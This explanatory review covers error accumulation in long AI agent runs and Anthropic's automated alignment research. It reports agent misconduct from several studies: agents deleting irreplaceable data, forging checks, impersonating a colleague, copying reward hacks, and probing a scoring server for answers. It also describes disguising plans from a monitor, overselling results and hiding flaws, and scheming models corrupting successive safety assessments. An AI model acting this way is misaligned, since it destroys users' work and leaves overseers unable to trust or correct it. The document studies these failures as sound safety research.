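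Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error at each step about 99 times less likely, so the lead need only grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The amount of computing also grows slowly. At this error rate, a three-vote lead takes just over three votes on average, because the first three nearly always agree. In the real run, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round, and almost all of the computing went into the first three rounds. The system got every move right even under a weaker rule, in which the first answer to collect three votes wins.

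The method requires someone to know how to divide the task into steps before it begins. This is possible for the Towers of Hanoi, which has a fixed recipe that any program can follow. The answers must also be short enough to compare. Two agents that choose the same move write the same thing, but two agents that each write a page of argument almost never do. In research, deciding on the next step is often most of the work. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem changed their plan on the seventh day, and voting on individual steps would not have led them to do that.

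### Random errors and shared ones

The calculation also assumes that every step has the same low error rate and that the votes are independent. In the million-step run, a few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that the agents tended to make the same mistake on those moves. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding answers with signs of trouble, such as being far too long, before counting the votes.

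Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one unusual step. By the formula, the right answer wins only 23% of the time if winning requires a three-vote lead, and less than 2% of the time if it requires a ten-vote lead. Once a wrong answer is more popular than the right one, extra votes make it more likely to win. If one step in 100,000 were like this, a million-step chain would contain about ten of them, and the final result would almost certainly be wrong.

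So the value of repeated attempts depends on which type of error is more common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that gives 12 every time has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A model that is equally likely to give 8 or 12 has no bias and a variance of 4, so its mean squared error is also 4. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n without changing the bias. With enough answers, the second model's average gets close to 10, while the first model's average stays at 12.

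The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests, and also trained small models on a mathematical task. In every case, variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. On long, difficult tasks, variance made up most of the error. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks size either made no difference or made the errors less consistent. As expected, combining several answers reduced the variance.

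This is moderately encouraging for long research projects, because repeated attempts can remove random errors. But the finding is about the share of error that comes from bias, and the bias itself can grow while its share falls. If a short task has an error of 10, with 6 from bias, and a long one has an error of 40, with 12 from bias, the share from bias has fallen from 60% to 30%, but the error from bias, which voting can't remove, has doubled. The models are also from the summer of 2025, and newer ones might behave differently.

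Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't take an action several times and keep the most common result, because some actions are irreversible. They also point out that researchers can't measure bias without knowing the right answer. If ten runs of a model agree about an open research question, the variance is low, but all ten may be wrong in the same way.

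## Where long agent runs go wrong and whether they recover

In a test with running totals, a wrong sum stays in the model's context and leads to more mistakes. In ordinary agent work a mistake can also stay in a file, a note or a plan that later steps use, and usually nobody has the right answer to compare it with. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, give a short example with files in a folder:

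1. The agent lists the files and saves the list as file_list.txt. The list goes into that file, so the screen stays empty.
2. The agent creates a new folder. The screen stays empty again, as it should.
3. The agent takes the empty screen to mean that there are no files, and answers 0.

Nothing crashed, and 0 is a perfectly possible number of files. Opening file_list.txt would have shown the mistake. In a longer project, every later step that used the count would be wrong too, even if the agent carried it out correctly. (The example is an illustration, since the team built at least some of its examples from known patterns of failure.)

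History error accumulation is the paper's term for mistakes that later steps reuse. In another of its examples, an agent builds a table but doesn't exclude deleted records, so every analysis based on the table gives a number that is too high. An AI judge assigned causes to 1,995 failed runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. It attributed more than half to bad planning and only about one run to history error accumulation, though one would expect such errors to be common in long runs.

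The counting method probably explains much of this. The published shares add up to 100%, so the judge apparently assigned one cause to each run. If an agent made a bad plan and then spent fifty steps building on it, the run would count as a planning error. Tracing how mistakes carry forward requires labeling the individual steps.

### Labeling every step

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs by agents based on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. In 1,851 of them the agent worked in a computer terminal, in 565 it repaired real software, and in 102 it analyzed biological data. A step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the computer's response. The team counted a step as a mistake if three things were true:

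- The agent made a decision that changed something, and wasn't just looking around.
- The decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.
- The decision took the task away from a solution.

Under these rules, the first mistake in the file example is the third step, because the agent could have opened the file.

Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. AI judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes into types, so the results about types are less certain than those about positions.

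A run recovers if it contains a mistake but still solves the task. The team's figures give roughly this breakdown:

| | Solved the task | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake found | 343 | 780 |
| No single first mistake | 810 | 588 |

Of the runs with a first mistake, 69.5% never recovered. The formula (1 − e)^n assumes that any error ruins the result, which is too pessimistic, because the 343 runs in the top row recovered from a mistake. The formula is too optimistic about the 588 failures in the bottom row, 43% of all failures, where several weak decisions added up and no single step was the turning point.

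### Bad plans and failed commands

Reasoning and planning errors make up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, make up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. If an agent wrongly assumes that a tool is installed and then issues six commands that need it, a simple count would show one reasoning error and six faulty actions, although better commands would not have helped.

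The judges also marked whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. The share that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, so most mistakes in that last third followed from earlier ones.

Mistakes also tend to come one after another. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because some tasks may be hard for the agent, making errors likely at every step.

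The team's data suggest that such differences between tasks are large. If every step had a 5.3% chance of a new mistake, about 18% of 31-step terminal runs would contain no mistakes, but 55% of the actual terminal runs, which average 31 steps, contained none. For software repair, the predicted share is 40% and the actual share is 54%. Mistakes are therefore concentrated in some runs, and the jump after a wrong step probably reflects both hard tasks and inherited errors.

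### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never acknowledged in its reasoning that anything had gone wrong. Agents that did notice usually did so because the computer displayed an error message. Without one, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether the agent recovered from it. In software repair, 76% of runs recovered whether or not the agent noticed its mistake. In terminal work, 18% recovered when the agent noticed and 16% when it didn't. Combining the two kinds of task can hide this. Suppose agents notice the mistake in 25 of 100 software runs and 75 of 100 terminal runs, and that 76% of the software runs and 17% of the terminal runs recover either way. In the combined group, 32% of the runs where the agent noticed would recover, against 61% of those where it didn't.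 Noticing would seem harmful only because it happened more often in terminal work, where recovery is rare.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of work to feedback. Software usually comes with tests, which can expose mistakes the agent has overlooked and confirm repairs. Terminal tasks offer less feedback, so an agent may know that something is wrong without finding a repair that works. In the biology runs, agents mostly missed their mistakes and failed to fix them, but these runs were few. The team describes its results on recovery and noticing mistakes as directional because the samples are small.

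The last step of a failed run looked correct in about 84% of software and terminal failures, so a person who read only the end would usually see nothing wrong. Passing runs can also include serious mistakes. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. Depending on the judge, 3 to 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action like this. Some other agents invented results or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check.

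### Why early choices are hard to undo

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied early mistakes in a simpler setting. Their agents answered questions by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The team set traps, links that look like the best next step but lead away from the answer, and compared four ways of choosing the next link.

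| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best-looking link | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Keep several of the best-looking paths | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Look a few steps ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE, the team's method | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE simulates several possible futures and uses their outcomes to re-evaluate the first step. It then takes only that step before planning again, so a bad estimate does less damage.

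The position of the first error mattered a lot for the two methods without lookahead, which rarely recovered from early errors. Agents that looked ahead recovered more consistently, wherever the first error was. The team also ran an experiment in which it chose the agents' first step. All the methods did about equally well when that step was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. This is stronger evidence than the patterns in Rahman's data because the team changed the first step itself.

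An agent can miss a large reward if it judges each link only by how it looks. In a small example, link a looks better than link b, but a is a dead end and b leads straight to a reward of size M. An agent that always takes the best-looking link gets 0, however large M is. Keeping the ten best-looking paths doesn't help if ten dead ends look better than b, because the agent drops b at the first step. The agent would find the reward if it looked one step past each link before choosing.

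FLARE needs a way to simulate what will happen, which is easy in a database where every link is known. Even there, about 70% of its first errors were fatal. A researcher often can't learn the result of an experiment without running it. Most of the detailed analysis also used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On a separate set of tool-use tasks, FLARE did raise the success rate of a standard agent from 61% to 78%.

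### Can another model find the first mistake?

If agents rarely repair their own mistakes, a second model could read the record and identify the step where the run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models to do this. The highest success rates were 26.8% on failed software runs and 32.3% on failed terminal runs. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of the software runs but came within three steps in 49%. On the shorter biology runs, it found the exact step 63% of the time. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

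*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of length more clearly. People labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful, and 20 models then did the same. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, agreed with people on 81.6% of steps but on the first error in only 65.8% of runs. (The 65.8% includes error-free runs in which the model correctly found no error, so it isn't comparable with Rahman's score.) On the longest quarter of runs, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points at finding the first error and by 4 to 13 at labeling steps.

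The labeling rules help explain why finding the first error is harder. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects it. A judge can label many of these later steps correctly without knowing which step introduced the error.

The same benchmark shows that a per-step error rate can make a model look more reliable than it is. Of the five models that produced the runs, a small Qwen model solved the fewest tasks, yet a fairly high share of its steps were correct. It often stopped early on difficult tasks, before it could make many mistakes.

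Rahman's team trained a model called Scout for the job. Scout has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), far fewer than the large models it competes with. Most steps in a run are correct, so a lazy judge could call every step correct and still be right most of the time. To prevent this, the training on failed runs rewarded the product

(share of correct steps recognized) × (share of wrong steps recognized)

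The lazy judge scores 1 × 0 = 0, although the two shares average 0.5. After this training, Scout found first mistakes more accurately than the large models did.

The team then had agents attempt each task several times and let Scout choose the best attempt.

| Tasks | Success with one attempt | Success when Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
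| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The first gain is seven or eight of 89 tasks, and the second is 12 of 500. The third gain suggests that the skill carries over a little, since Scout was not trained on biology. Scout is more suitable for research than voting because it can choose among attempts that look completely different, while voting requires answers that match.

Choosing among finished attempts requires several full runs, can't help if every attempt failed, and can't restore files an agent has already deleted. The team suggests that a model like Scout could stop an agent at its first mistake, but hasn't tested this.

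### Evidence that nobody used

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked which safeguards could have caught each error. They describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the account still renamed and no code copied. Evidence of the mix-up had appeared twice in the record. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would not have undone the new name, because the change was in the company's system.

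The team then had Claude read 95 failed multi-agent runs. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents ignored this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

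| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge who reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A description of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the real files or pages before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when the work is stuck | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it after a restore. Recording sources was the most direct safeguard more often than any other measure, mainly because it would have blocked invented facts. Similarly, every proof in the proof assistant Lean has to refer to the results it uses.

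These percentages are judgments from reading the records. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, and no person has checked Claude's labels. The team also found 34 runs in which agents responded to a problem but never fully removed the error. This makes agents look worse at recovering than they are, because the sample contains only failed runs. A run in which the repair worked would probably have succeeded and been left out.

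The study also found labelling errors in a public collection of agent runs. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the collection, a content filter had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of those 25 failures, the labels named a different agent as the cause. Other researchers use this collection to test methods for working out which agent caused a failure, so a method can score well by naming the wrong agent.

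### How mistakes pass between agents

An error can enter a run before the team starts work. In ten of the 95 failed runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task, so the team never saw the original task.

Agents can also copy each other's behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that fit a theory. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it as intended. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had learned to cheat also did so on new tasks.

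Teammates rarely caught these mistakes. A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs, in 17 by the agent that had made the mistake or the agent in charge, in 9 by a tool or a verifier, and in only 3 by another agent. Verification went wrong in 44 runs. Some verifiers approved an invented fact, some started from the same information as the first agent and reached the same wrong decision, and some checked a solution against a garbled version of the task. A second verifier with the same information would probably make the same mistake, so giving the first one evidence that the team had ignored would help much more.

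Google DeepMind's mathematics agents also work as a team, but a computer can check their main theorems. Most other research has no such check, so a false claim can pass from one agent to the next and into the final answer.

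## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published the two best-documented studies so far in which teams of AI agents, in this case Claude, did alignment research with little human help. In both studies the agents tried to raise a score, which is a stronger check than most research has, and they did much better than people had. It is less clear how much of the improvement is real, because a mistake in the score, the judge or the agents' shared notes could affect everything built on it.

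### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. To study this problem on a small scale, researchers use a weak AI model in place of the human supervisors and have it train a stronger model. Many of the weak model's answers are wrong, and the researchers test whether the stronger model can still learn to do better than its teacher.

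Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and the student were small open models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Their main task was to judge which of two chat replies is better. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

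Each agent thought of an idea, wrote the code, trained models and sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. It then posted its findings and code where the other agents could read them. People chose the problem, the models and the data. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Otherwise the agents planned their own work. In early trials a fixed workflow made them worse, because it led them to run full experiments before testing an idea on a small scale.

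Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. When the agents didn't have different starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The server scored the agents on test data they had not trained on, but they could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents use the test data to choose between methods. The winning method would therefore probably score lower than 0.97 on fresh data.

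A better test is to try a method on a different subject. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, with the code score about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method relied on the strong model's first guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

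The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system. The method raised the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial badly, but they also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

Anthropic's summary says that the team tried the agents' most effective method in this trial, but the technical report identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, which was not the best. Someone who read only the summary would think that the best method had failed at full scale, when nobody had tried it at that scale.

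### Ten alignment failures

The second study, from August, is the one on ten kinds of bad behavior. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave each kind to a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, which trained a small open model to reduce it:

1. Four other agents survey the published research and write a shared guide to it.
2. Each researcher agent reads the guide, the leaderboard and its own notes, searches the web and picks a method.
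3. It writes a short paper describing the method. Nobody can change the paper once results exist.
4. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies a stronger model's behavior. Another check compares the code with the paper.
5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
6. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result to a forum that all five agents can read.

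Each agent then starts again with an empty context and a file of notes, for up to 48 hours. People chose the ten failures, wrote the rules and selected the benchmarks after reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark.

For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the method closed. A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half of the remaining 60 points. With three to five benchmarks per failure, the agents had to raise the geometric mean:

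(c₁ × c₂ × ... × cₙ)^(1/n)

If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, it scores 43%, a little below the ordinary average of 50%. If the last figure drops to 0, the score is 0, so an agent can't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

The table gives the winning scores from Chen and colleagues' main runs and the size of the larger model on which they retested each method.

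| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits the measure instead of doing the task | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | says what it knows is false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in data it reads | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | lets a person's group affect what it writes | 60% | 2× |
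| Privacy violation | reveals personal information | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | does harm or acts covertly to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | sounds sure of what it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 4.7 times larger, but those models were still small, with 14 billion parameters compared with 3 billion.

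### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year of experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which the team then ran. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

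The human researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the two groups' scores as a direct comparison. An idea also scored 0 if there was even a single benchmark it didn't improve, which put untested ideas at a severe disadvantage. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above 0. A researcher who could have run the method once might have noticed the problem and fixed it.

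On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with the researchers' 20%. But the 85% averages only the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the agents' best with the researchers' best, it reports that the agents lead by 20%.

In the jailbreak results, the best human idea closed only 10% of the gap, but the five agents needed 14.5 hours to beat it. The study is good evidence that agents that can run many experiments find better methods than people who can't run any. It doesn't show which would find better methods if both could experiment, or how the agents compare with the strongest researchers at AI companies.

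### Human starting ideas

After the first study, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". Chen and colleagues tested whether agents still needed that help. They started 30 new runs with one human idea each and let the agents in 30 other runs choose their own ideas. The two groups did about equally well.

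In a further test on jailbreaks, each of the five agents in a team received a different human idea. These teams began with a wider range of methods, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

This seems to contradict the first study, where different starting points helped a lot, but the starting points in April were vague directions and those in August were detailed proposals. Wen and colleagues had also found that detailed ideas written in advance, in that case by Claude, led to much worse results than vague directions.

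Every run began with a survey of published research, so the result also doesn't show that the agents could do without human ideas altogether. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. A researcher who proposes something close to published work adds little that the agents haven't already read.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

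AI companies would most like to use such agents on their own next models. As an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only a little of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

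The two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. This test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could align a much more capable successor.

The score came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds difficult conversations with the model under test and a judge model rates the tested model's behavior. Sonnet 5 used the same score to choose its best data, so the score can't serve as an independent test. Anthropic calls the data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that procedure must address more problems than the ten in the audit. Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to overall alignment, and did not check whether the improvement lasts through further training on other tasks.

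### When the score misses something

An agent that raises its score on a benchmark may have found a method that works only on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a related one, and it made the model worse on another (−12%). In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimized for a different benchmark, and almost none of their gains carried over to the others. The main study used several benchmarks per failure to prevent this.

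Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, twelve agents worked on ten kinds of failure at once. Their highest-scoring version reached 48 but was disqualified because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Chen and colleagues had expected this problem and set up the refusal check in advance. Without it, the version that scored 48 would have won, and later work might have started from a less useful model.

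The checks on general ability in the main study were weaker. They rejected a method only if the drop was too large to be due to chance, and with 200 test questions a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. The winning methods made models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten falls in a row would happen about one time in a thousand, though the ten results aren't fully independent because the same questions were used every time. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse and doesn't certify that ability is unchanged.

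Losses like these could build up. Suppose a company applies five such methods one after another and compares each new model only with the one before. If each method lowers the score by 10 points, every step passes, but the final model scores 50 points lower than the first. This could not happen in the study because every method started from the original model. A company could prevent it by also comparing each new model with the first.

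### Claude judging Claude

In the August study, Claude models wrote the survey, proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating. In the main Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 held the conversations and judged them. If Claude models tend to overlook some subtle form of deception, the agents could leave it in place and the judge could miss it too. Because these errors would be correlated, repeating the audit would not reveal them. Some of the benchmarks reduce this risk by using fixed rules instead of an AI judge.

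The audits also raise doubts about the top-ranked methods on the leaderboard. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods at different ranks. Lower scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winning method was no safer than a mid-ranked one, and a method ranked near the bottom was worse than no training, although its benchmark score was slightly positive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that four methods per failure are too few to establish a pattern. But if the pattern is real, the agents spent much of their effort on gains that don't show up outside the benchmarks.

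### Shared notes and lucky winners

In a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% of the gap with the shared forum and 17% without it, though each figure comes from a single run. But the forum also makes it easy for mistakes to spread. If one agent misreads a result and posts that a good method fails, the other four may never try it. An error in the survey would reach all five agents before they began.

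The agents also tended to converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published technique. Five agents working on variations of one idea provide much less independent evidence than five using different approaches. When Chen and colleagues required new methods to be more original, the winning method for power seeking did much better in the audit, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse.

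Choosing the best of many attempts adds another error. Suppose 150 methods all have a true score of 50, and each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about 5 points. The best-looking method will score about 63, so anyone who builds on it will overestimate it by about 13 points. Real methods differ in quality, so the effect is probably smaller. Chen and colleagues warn about this bias in their comparison with human ideas. The Petri audit in the main study protects best against it, because they did not use its results to choose a method.

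### Cheating for a higher score

The agents in the first study cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to ignore the teacher and pick that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others retrained the same model with different random settings and kept the luckiest result.

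Some agents extracted the correct answers for the five examples they were least sure about from the scoring server. They submitted a full set of predictions, changed one and submitted again, then used the change in score to tell whether the old or new answer was right.

Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on harder problems of the same type.

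For the August study, the team hid the test examples and had Claude models read the full record of every attempt. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In 10, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some attempts involved more than one of these). One lucky resubmission reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none of the winning methods came from cheating.

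The true number may be higher, since the monitor counts only the cheating it detects. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, though future models might not.

Another research team has seen similar behavior in its own runs, in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours. In one run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post that an AI judge would score. They submitted the post about 150 times but barely changed it, because they had worked out that the judge's scores varied at random and were waiting for a high one. When the researchers asked them to do real research instead, they went back to trying to get a high score.

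In a different run, the researcher in charge at first thought every agent had stayed on task. The team then questioned copies of the agents about what they had been doing at various points, and found that one had submitted more than ten near-identical entries to benefit from noise. Reading the agents' work helped little because their descriptions became harder to understand as the run went on. Anthropic's August study has a sensible solution to this problem, which is to require the agent to explain each method in full in a short paper before it trains anything.

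In the same team's most successful run, the first attempts already reached the maximum score, which made the score useless. The agents therefore designed harder tests of their own and found a method that passed them. They did much the same when the team repeated the run.

### Work that looks better than it is

Cheating does more damage when later work builds on it. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described a case in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had several agents try to raise a score in parallel, then asked another model to combine their approaches. One approach looked much better than the rest because it was blatantly cheating. The combining model didn't report this, and Greenblatt wasted time having it tune the mixture. When he asked directly, it immediately reported the cheating.

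In another case, an agent wrote test questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but it accidentally included the result of one step in the questions. It showed Greenblatt a neat sample and didn't mention the problem until he asked whether there was one. Any experiment that used those questions would have overestimated how well models reason.

Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work on hard tasks, left parts undone and played down problems. He had not seen them tell clear, deliberate lies. Using a second model as a reviewer helped, but confident write-ups sometimes misled the reviewer, even when he had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. A run that cheated could therefore get a better review than an honest run that had achieved more.

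His account draws mostly on his own experience, and he tends to give agents unusually hard tasks and leave them to work alone. More specific instructions and repeated reviews solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, but they needed his judgment and slowed the work down. He gave a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He expected it to last longer on work that even experts find hard to judge. That includes much of the alignment research that has no benchmark, where an unnoticed error could affect decisions about whether a model is safe.

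## Safety assessments built from AI-produced research

Before a company releases a new AI model, somebody has to judge how dangerous it is. If AI agents did most of the research behind that judgment, errors like the ones Greenblatt found could affect the decision. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that a company could then release a dangerous model while fully believing it was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. They report no new experiments, so their case depends on reasoning and on examples from other studies.

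### From one generation to the next

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that draws on several earlier proposals. It starts with a current model, Agent 0, and a more capable successor, Agent 1:

1. People confirm that Agent 0 isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1.
3. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that Agent 1 is scheming.
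4. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then helps with the research on Agent 2.

The steps repeat with each new model, and people hand over more of the work each time. They hope each model is only a little more capable than the last, so that the old one can still do the research the new one requires.

Each assessment depends on all the earlier ones. If the assessment of Agent 1 is wrong, a scheming model helps to produce the evidence about Agent 2, and the problem carries over to every later assessment. Suppose each assessment independently has a 2% chance of clearing a scheming model. By the formula (1 − e)^n, the probability that ten assessments in a row are all right is 0.98^10, or 82%, so there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. Mathematicians could often repair a faulty argument later, but a scheming model might obstruct attempts to correct a faulty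 assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 might be scheming from the start and sabotage the research. Or nobody might find a way to align the next model, in which case the researchers would at least know they had failed.

### Tasks that people judge badly

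Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether the result is right. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are examples. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, but many are still easy to supervise. For example, hardly anyone could define exactly what a bus looks like, but people reliably recognize one in a photograph.

The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Reviewers of these tasks tend to make the same mistake, so adding more reviewers helps little. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

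An overall safety assessment requires at least two tasks of this type. Researchers can't give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real model. A misjudgment here produces an error in a single piece of research, which Bowkis and colleagues call an output-level failure.

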